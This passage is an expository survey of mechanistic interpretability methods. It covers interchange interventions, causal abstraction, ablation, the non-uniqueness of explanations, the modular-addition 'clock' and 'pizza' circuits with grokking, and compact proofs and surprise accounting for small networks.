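| Nothing that the network uses | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | (1 + 2) + 6 = 9 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 4 + (2 + 8) = 14 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 |

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself, with 6 as the third number and a sum that isn't 4 + 5. This is why it can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same outputs.

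One successful swap proves little, because different proposals can predict the same output. If the second run had used 1, 2 and 3, the proposal that the place holds the sum of the last two numbers would also have predicted 9, since 4 + (2 + 3) is 9. The strict definition therefore requires the algorithm and the network to agree for every pair of inputs. There are 1,000 ways to choose three digits, which makes a million pairs. If the algorithm and the network agree on all of them, the translation preserves structure in the sense that h(g(x)) = f(h(x)), both in normal runs and under interventions.

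An algorithm can give the right output for every input and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper contains a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers with three ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

output = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 2

For 7 and 3, the units hold 4, 0 and 10, so the output is 7. The paper simplifies this network to an algorithm that works out which number is larger and then outputs that number, with h₁ and h₂ together holding the result of the comparison. For 2 and 5, h₁ and h₂ are 0 and 3. If we copy those values into the run on 7 and 3, the algorithm predicts that the network will treat the second number as the larger one and output 3. The network instead outputs (0 + 3 + 10) / 2, which is 6.5. The paper presents the algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but by this test it isn't one. A more faithful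 account is that the network adds half the difference between the numbers to half their sum. This account gives 6.5, because the swap changes the difference to 3 and leaves the sum at 10.

### From exact agreement to a score

An explanation of a trained network rarely matches the network's output after every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. Geiger and colleagues think the right measure of faithfulness depends on how the explanation will be used, since people may need a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs and only a rough one for others.

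The 2021 paper tested the method on a hard language task. The task is to determine whether one sentence, such as "every baker eats no bread", implies another, such as "no angry baker eats no bread", contradicts it or does neither. A logician would compare the sentences phrase by phrase and combine the results in a tree. BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of the test cases right, and an older kind of network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partially followed the tree, but found no sign of this in the older network. This supports the idea that BERT did better because it had learned something like the logician's procedure, although two networks are too few to establish it.

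In a trained network, a variable is often spread over many units, and each unit takes part in several variables. Suppose two activations p and q both vary with a sum and with other things, but (p + q)/√2 varies only with the sum. Swapping either activation alone would not swap the sum. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for such cases. The method uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations after which a few coordinates hold the variable. The experimenter swaps those coordinates and reverses the rotation.

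Geiger and colleagues used the method on a network trained to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They couldn't tell from the weights how the network did this, but a suitable rotation showed that it followed the obvious algorithm of comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the two results.

An explanation can also be only partly true of a network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 5 to 11, algorithms that first add two of the numbers reached only intermediate accuracy, whichever two they added. The network seems to move gradually from holding three separate numbers to holding their total. It would be partly true to say that the network adds the first two numbers and then the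 third, and also partly true to say that it starts with a different pair.

### Removing parts

A simpler intervention, called ablation, is to remove a part of the network and see what the network can no longer do. The network still has to compute with some number at every place, so removing a part means replacing its activations, usually with zeros, their average over many inputs, or activations from an unrelated input. The choice of replacement matters because, in the network that adds three digits, for example, all zeros at the place that holds the sum might be a pattern that never occurs in normal use. A wrong answer would then show that the network needs something there, but not what it needs.

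Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the replacement depend on the explanation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing hypotheses through "behavior-preserving resampling interventions". If a place holds only the sum of the first two numbers, then its activations from a run that begins with 8 and 1 should work just as well in a run that begins with 4 and 5, since both pairs sum to 9. The experimenter makes many such replacements at once, and she can use activations from any run for parts that play no role according to the explanation. If the network's performance drops, the explanation is wrong somewhere.

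The method is lenient towards vague explanations. Suppose someone claims that the place holds both numbers separately, when in fact it holds only their sum. This claim allows replacements only from other runs that begin with 4 and 5, and these wouldn't change the answer. The false explanation passes because it allows so few replacements. An interchange intervention that tries to change one number and keep the other would test this claim better.

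Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a connected subset of a network's parts that is supposed to produce some behaviour. Circuits have become the usual form of explanation, but there are others. Barez and colleagues recount that in the 1990s researchers explained some networks that read their input one symbol at a time by sorting the networks' activations into a small number of states and recording which state followed which.

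In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described one of the best-known circuits, found in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana, the indirect object. To judge how faithful such a circuit is, researchers compare its outputs with the whole network's. Wang and colleagues compared the gap between the scores of the two names. If the gap stays about the same when only the circuit is working, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

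Ayonrinde and Jaburi give this work as their example of behavioural faithfulness. The comparison is stronger than the one for a surrogate, because the circuit consists of the network's own parts. But it doesn't test the descriptions of what each part does, because the gap between the scores would be the same if someone found the right parts and described them all wrongly. Evidence for the descriptions has to come from interventions on the individual parts.

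### Too many explanations

If these tests worked perfectly, only one explanation of a given behaviour should pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that a computer could try nearly every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

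There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second and whether the second is 1 without the first, and outputs 1 if either holds. These algorithms have different intermediate results, so it should be possible to find out which one a network uses.

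Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions that researchers commonly take:

1. Starting from the parts, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical steps, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.
2. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidates and looked for places in the network that could hold their intermediate results. They found 159 places or combinations of places that passed every interchange intervention, and both algorithms were among the successes.

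As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the second. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

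These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can run the same algorithm in two places, and then both explanations are correct about what their parts can do. The task also gives an investigator very little evidence, because XOR has only four combinations of inputs. When the researchers trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. A large network with many tasks and little spare capacity might allow fewer explanations.

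So far, we can only hope that the problem disappears in large networks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. If any circuit works for the earlier layers, the whole network has at least that many. Méloux and colleagues rightly say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size has to show why.

Their results seem to conflict with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. Strictly speaking, both can be right, because there may be one correct account of what a network does on normal inputs even if the available tests cannot pick it out. But in that case, a good score on such a test is weaker evidence that an explanation is the correct one than it seems, especially if nobody has looked for a rival that scores as well.

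One proposed remedy is to require that an explanation account for every part of the network, unless the investigator shows that any part it omits makes no difference. This would rule out some of the 85 circuits, since many omit units that the whole network uses. Another remedy is to require several kinds of evidence at once, as neuroscientists do. Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up the demand for a single explanation. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

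That last comparison is only partly apt. A physicist can derive one formulation from the other, so can choose whichever is more convenient. But an engineer repairing a network needs to know which units hold which result, and two incompatible answers would lead to different repairs.

### Maps that fit anything

A further problem is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how activations are translated into variables, although distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear operations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers fits almost any network that also gives them.

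The proof's most important assumptions are that no layer loses any information about the input, and that every possible answer can result from some state of each layer. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated map can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer. The agreement is perfect, but it comes from the computation in the map.

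Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by using a second network as the map. On the task with two pairs of objects, a linear map had found the algorithm's variables easily in the early layers and with difficulty in the third. This difference disappeared with the more powerful map, which even reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

They then tried sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. With the powerful map, this algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less well. Those two models can't do the task, and an explanation of how a network solves a problem can't be true of a network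 that doesn't solve it.

The theorem covers almost any algorithm, but the experiments did not succeed for every algorithm tested. One algorithm for the pairs of objects copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. For this algorithm, even the powerful map got only about 50% of the swaps right, which is no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map.

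The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. With linear maps, the algorithm for the names came close to fitting the largest model only at the end of its training, and the score rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should with a sensible measure. But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and some may not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. It also reports that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained language model. This gives the restriction some support in language models, though most researchers have looked with linear tools.

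Geiger and colleagues would allow any way of dividing a network into separate features and treat its usefulness as a hypothesis to test, rather than build the assumption into the theory. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

A more promising restriction is to require that the map also work on new kinds of inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the powerful map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. It had learned facts about particular names rather than where the model stores the order of names in general. The new inputs have to differ in some such way, because the map was accurate on new sentences that used familiar names. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network. If the score is just as high there,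 it is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

Even a linear map can mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a swap may activate a dormant pathway, which plays no part in normal runs. The output then changes as predicted, but for the wrong reason. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves this dispute. It does if someone only wants to steer the network, but if they want to know how the network normally arrives at its answer, an explanation that describes an unused pathway is false.

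### A chip with a known design

A method is easier to judge when the right answer is already known. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience methods this way, by studying a simulated processor as if it were a brain. The processor was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from its 3,510 transistors up to the units that store and add numbers. Its "behaviour" was to start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

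Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. Knowing that a game fails without a transistor is not enough to establish what the transistor does.

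Other methods did no better. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel displayed had a certain brightness, much as a visual neuron might respond to light, but none of the examples directly helped set the brightness. The average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation. A statistical method for finding how regions influence each other got several connections right but missed an obvious one. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing, but finding these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

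A brain is very different from a processor, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, and so is a trained network. Their experiments also covered only the start of three complicated games, and they suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Even so, interpretability researchers should take the results seriously, because ablating part of a network closely resembles removing transistors, and a probe can find a correlation as misleading as the one with brightness.

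None of these methods started from a proposal about how the chip works. Jonas and Kording thought a good proposal would be fairly easy to test, and that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one region might be able to find an adder. That person could copy the signal for a carried digit from one run into another and check whether the sum changes by exactly that digit's value.

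## A network that learned to add, explained

A good proposal about how a device works is easier to test than to find. Nanda and colleagues found one for the trained adder from a pattern in its weights. The first weights produce 128 activations, each of which rises and falls in regular waves as the input number goes from 0 to 112.

A Fourier transform splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies, much as one can split a chord into notes. A list of 113 values can contain 56 frequencies, but the adder's first weights used only six to any significant extent, and its later layers used only five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave with a frequency of 14 completes 14 cycles over the 113 values.

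### Adding by turning

Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle. Frequency k places the number a at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

or 360k/113 degrees. This takes care of the remainder, because adding 113 to a number adds exactly k full turns and leads back to the same point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the method with a slide rule, which places numbers along a line. On a line, something would still have to subtract 113 when the sum got too big.

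The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. To add two angles, it uses identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so they can be stored in the last set of weights, and this step needs only multiplication by weights and addition. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when c equals a + b modulo 113. The score for c adds up the five frequencies, each with its own strength α:

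score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Take 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37. At frequency 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.602 degrees. After removing full turns, 100 is at 140.18 degrees and 50 is at 70.09 degrees. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.27 degrees, which is also the angle frequency 14 gives to 37. The score for 37 is therefore (−0.864)² + (−0.504)², or 1.

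One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the correct answer would win by only a tiny margin. At frequency 14, the eight steps from 37 to 45 make almost a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998, just below the score of 1 for 37. Frequency 35 places 45 nearly opposite 37, so 45 scores −0.99. The table shows the scores of four answers if all five frequencies have equal strength.

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
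|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Among the wrong answers, 53 and 21 tie for the highest score. Being close to the right answer does not help, since 38 is only one away and scores much lower than either.

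### What happened when they changed the network

With only five adjustable numbers, the formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and all possible answers. A good fit alone would not show that the network uses these waves, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

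| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 ReLU units with simple wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the formula | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the five frequencies' sines and cosines from the ReLU layer's output | 5.27 |

The last result shows that the network depends on these waves, since it does worse than guessing without them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss a lot, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The two changes that simplified the scores improved the network, so the other 5% of the variation does not help it add.

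Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

The evidence is weaker for the middle of the computation, where the network has to multiply one wave by another. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it takes from each position by a weight that depends on the inputs. In all four attention heads, that weight was very nearly a wave of a single frequency. But only two heads produced the required products, for frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly strengthened the signal. The products for 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come largely from the ReLU layer. Nanda and colleagues showed that this layer outputs the right waves, but did not explain how it produces them.

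### The delay before generalising

The adder answered its training pairs correctly long before it could answer new ones. Researchers had already reported this delay, called grokking, in 2022. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only those frequencies, and without them.

In the first 1,400 rounds the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400 its accuracy hardly changed, but its answers on the training pairs depended increasingly on those frequencies. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, while the pressure towards small weights was removing what it had memorised. The mechanism had therefore formed gradually before the sudden change in behaviour.

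The explanation is that memorising needs larger weights than the general method does, and the difference grows with the number of training pairs. This fits the results of varying the training. Without pressure to keep the weights small, or a substitute for it, the network never generalised. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised at once, and when trained on 20% or less, it had not generalised after 40,000 rounds.

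Barez and colleagues report that Varma and others developed this idea into a theory of competition between two circuits, and that the theory predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when its training continues on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, in which a network generalises late and only partly. These results are better evidence for the theory than a good fit to known results would be, because nobody had seen either effect when it was predicted.

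### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks can use a different method. They called the method described above "the clock". They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that both numbers always received equal weight. The networks with fixed attention learned to add even though fixed attention cannot multiply waves.

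These networks take the point halfway between the two numbers' positions instead of adding the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 all make 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre and 3. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also make 6 after wrapping around, lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza because the lines cut the disc into slices. It needs absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, rather than products.

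The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the clock, though the sums differ. The pizza formula therefore has an extra factor that shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing a fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

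They also mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method fairly sharply as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched later. All of them gave perfect answers, so their accuracy didn't reveal the switch.

Many networks seemed to use neither method. Only 34% of the successful single-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. In some networks, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

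### Opening the ReLU layer

The pizza account had the same gap as the clock account. Zhong and colleagues found what the ReLU layer does by running every input through it, which amounts to writing out a table, but they did not explain how the layer does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for networks with fixed attention.

The midpoint of two numbers lies at half the angle of their sum, or directly opposite, so the layer has to double the angle. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction φ, and its output weights point in the direction 2φ. The units' preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up all their contributions approximates an integral:

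∫ ReLU[cos(s/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − wc)

Here s is w(a + b), and φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the clock's score for c, apart from the constant ⅔. Each unit adds one thin rectangle under the curve, just as students do when they estimate areas before learning calculus. The pattern held in another 150 networks.

This explains why no single unit seems to add. Each unit makes a crude, lopsided contribution, but the errors mostly cancel because the directions are so evenly spread. Yip and colleagues also found that the networks use extra waves, at twice each main frequency, to compensate for the pizza algorithm's weakness with opposite numbers, which explains why the final scores of some pizza networks look more like those of a clock network.

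He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubling and cancelling of errors in networks without attention, trained to add modulo 23. They also explained where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, every unit contains a little of each frequency by chance. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned with the output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. This would explain why different random starting weights lead to different frequencies, although their proofs cover simplified versions of training.

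Neither group analyzed the ReLU layer of the original adder, which adds modulo 113 and has ordinary attention. That layer plausibly does something similar, but this is an extrapolation.

### Whether the clock exists

Two papers from 2025, by largely the same authors, challenge the idea that networks learn two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clock and pizza as versions of one procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number by its remainders for smaller divisors. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

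A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 favours 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53, and the other frequencies rule out all of these except 37. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the same pattern in networks trained on a wide range of moduli.

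This description covers more networks because it leaves out how each one combines the waves. That makes it a good account of what the networks have in common, but someone repairing a particular network would still need to know whether it takes midpoints.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further, claiming that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the ReLU units. In a clock network, these inputs should form a ring for each frequency, because attention should already have added the angles. In a pizza network, they should fill a disc, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock and found a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs, and those with ordinary attention were nearly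 indistinguishable from those with fixed attention.

The case against the clock is strong for the networks studied, which add modulo 59. It does not cover the original adder, where two of the heads do appear to multiply waves. Everyone in the dispute still agrees with the earlier account that these networks place the numbers on circles, use several frequencies and give the highest score to the answer where the waves line up. They disagree about the steps between the circles and the scores, where the original evidence was weakest.

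### Rival accounts of shuffling

Addition modulo 113 is what mathematicians call a group, a set of things that one can combine and undo. Another group is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks learn all such tasks by a general version of the clock, in which the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. For addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle.

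Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). Their account uses cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that share some feature, such as moving the first object to the third place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to the third place, and the next moves whatever is in third place to the fifth, the first object ends up fifth. A few such facts are enough to identify the combined rearrangement without using matrices.

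The results in *A Toy Model of Universality* already gave reason to doubt its account. Its formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the scores for addition modulo 113, but only 59% for one network that combined rearrangements of five objects and 46% to 68% for the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon. Yet the rearrangement network easily passed the removal tests. Its loss fell when the researchers kept only the components in their account and rose enormously when they removed those components. As with the circuit in GPT-2 small, passing these tests did not confirm the description of what the parts do.

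Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then proposed a third account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and checked it with short proofs about the networks' performance. Stander's networks remain a standard test case, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) takes its task, network design and training method from them.

Circles also appear outside these small networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model not trained specifically to add. The model uses the same circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It has no separate circle of 12 for the months. Like the small adder, Llama uses circles, but their sizes are different.

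### Putting the account to the test

A person who knows this account can answer questions about the trained adder that its parameter file would not have helped her answer. Suppose somebody removes frequency 52 from the scores. In the table for 100 + 50, the right answer's score drops from 5 to 4, and the score for 53 rises from 2.6 to 3.2. She can therefore say that the network should still be correct but much less certain, and that any mistakes will mostly be off by 16. The same holds for every pair, because the formula depends only on how far c is from the sum. She has assumed that the frequencies have equal strengths, and would need the real strengths to say how close the result will be.

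She can also predict how other networks will fail. A damaged pizza network should make mistakes on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on its remaining circles, whereas a damaged clock network should be off by particular amounts whatever the pair. Zhong and colleagues saw the pattern predicted for the pizza network.

The account also passes a modest test of repair. Nanda and colleagues took the adder from a stage of training when it could not yet answer new pairs reliably, and made it more accurate by keeping only the five frequencies in its scores. They had a reason for choosing that change, and it required no further training. But they found the frequencies by studying the finished network, so they could not have made the repair before training finished.

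Rebuilding is harder to judge, because a copy has to match the network's steps as well as its answers. A program that follows the formula will match the first and last steps, but it will match the middle step only if the ReLU layer works as Yip and colleagues found in other networks.

The account has the same gap for single units. Deleting one of the 44 units that mostly carry frequency 14 would make that wave slightly weaker and less regular, and probably wouldn't change any answers. But 79 of the 512 units do not fit a single frequency well, and the account gives little indication of what deleting one of them would do.

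The account is also of little help in understanding networks that nobody has trained yet. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would start to generalise, only recognise afterwards that it had been getting closer. Work by He and colleagues has made some progress on predicting which frequencies a network will end up using. There may be no account of this kind for the networks that did not seem to arrange their numbers in circles.

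## Measuring how much an explanation leaves out

The account of the trained adder has known gaps, such as the 79 ReLU units that do not fit a single frequency. The share of variation a formula explains is a poor guide to how serious such gaps are. The formula for the adder's scores leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, yet the network adds slightly better without that 5%. In another network, the unexplained 5% might determine whether the network handles an important kind of input correctly.

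Researchers have proposed three stricter measures. An explanation does well on the first if it leads to a short proof that the network is accurate, on the second if it leaves few coincidences unexplained, and on the third if a program can use it to estimate the network's accuracy with less computation than testing it on random inputs would take.

### Short proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of small transformers into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no ReLU units, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

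The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 7, 36, 41, then 41 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as 36. An input such as 40, 40, 40, 41 is harder, because the three 40s together get almost as much attention as the 41.

Running such a network on all 16,777,216 inputs proves how accurate it is and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. A shorter proof has to skip some inputs, and an explanation can justify skipping them. The network's output depends on a weighted average of the numbers it copies. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones. They call this a cubic proof because its length grows with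 the cube of the number of possible values. Their sub-cubic proofs are shorter still, and some treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, with an allowance for the error this introduces.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
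| Sub-cubic, without a trick for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof must hold no matter what the unexplained parts of the network do. An ordinary ablation replaces the outputs of those parts with zeros or averages, but a proof has to use the values that would do the most damage. An explanation that omits something important therefore gives a weak guarantee, though never a false one. Gross and colleagues also used proofs of this kind to compare networks, and the guarantee was tighter for those whose attention depended almost entirely on size. The relationship was moderate, with an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case.

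By this measure, people understand a network to the extent that they can safely skip cases. The measure has to count both the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee. Running the adder on all 12,769 pairs proves that it is always right but doesn't show how it adds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity. It also notes that getting more than a trivial guarantee generally takes an explanation of the mechanism, though checking every case is an exception.

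A shorter proof for the adder could start from the score formula. If the five frequencies have equal strength, the right answer scores 5.0 and the best wrong answer 2.6, for every pair. The proof would then only need to show that the parts of the scores the formula misses never close this gap of 2.4. The hard part is showing this without running every pair. Yip and colleagues found a way to do it for the ReLU layer of the networks they studied. That layer approximates an integral by adding up thin rectangles, and the error of each rectangle is at most its width multiplied by how much the curve can change across it. Both follow from the weights, so one calculation bounds the layer's error for all inputs.

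Most networks have no such curve. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues met is what they call compounding structureless errors. Suppose a calculation contains 1,000 errors, each either 0.01 too high or too low. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it includes a reason why the errors can't all have the same sign. When Gross and colleagues simplified all the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

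They also point out that these are tiny networks on a toy task, and that the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about how the networks work.

### Counting coincidences

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published at the same time in 2024, concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but they expect it because nothing suggests that any digit is more common than the others. ARC wants explanations of networks to allow the same kind of reasoning. Such an explanation assumes that parts of the network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and can then be revised. ARC produced one for the networks that find the largest number, and its estimates came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

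Without proof, there has to be some other way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC's method is to count how surprising the network's behaviour remains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The first term measures the surprise of everything in the explanation that happened to work out by chance. The second term measures how surprising the behaviour would still be if the explanation were true.

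ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight inputs, each true or false, and two halves that both receive all eight. A final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC considers four explanations of increasing depth:

1. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs might as well have been a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.
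2. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits remain, for a total of 107.25.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern, so when one half is true the other is slightly more likely to be false. This costs another 15 bits and raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. The total is 107.17 bits.
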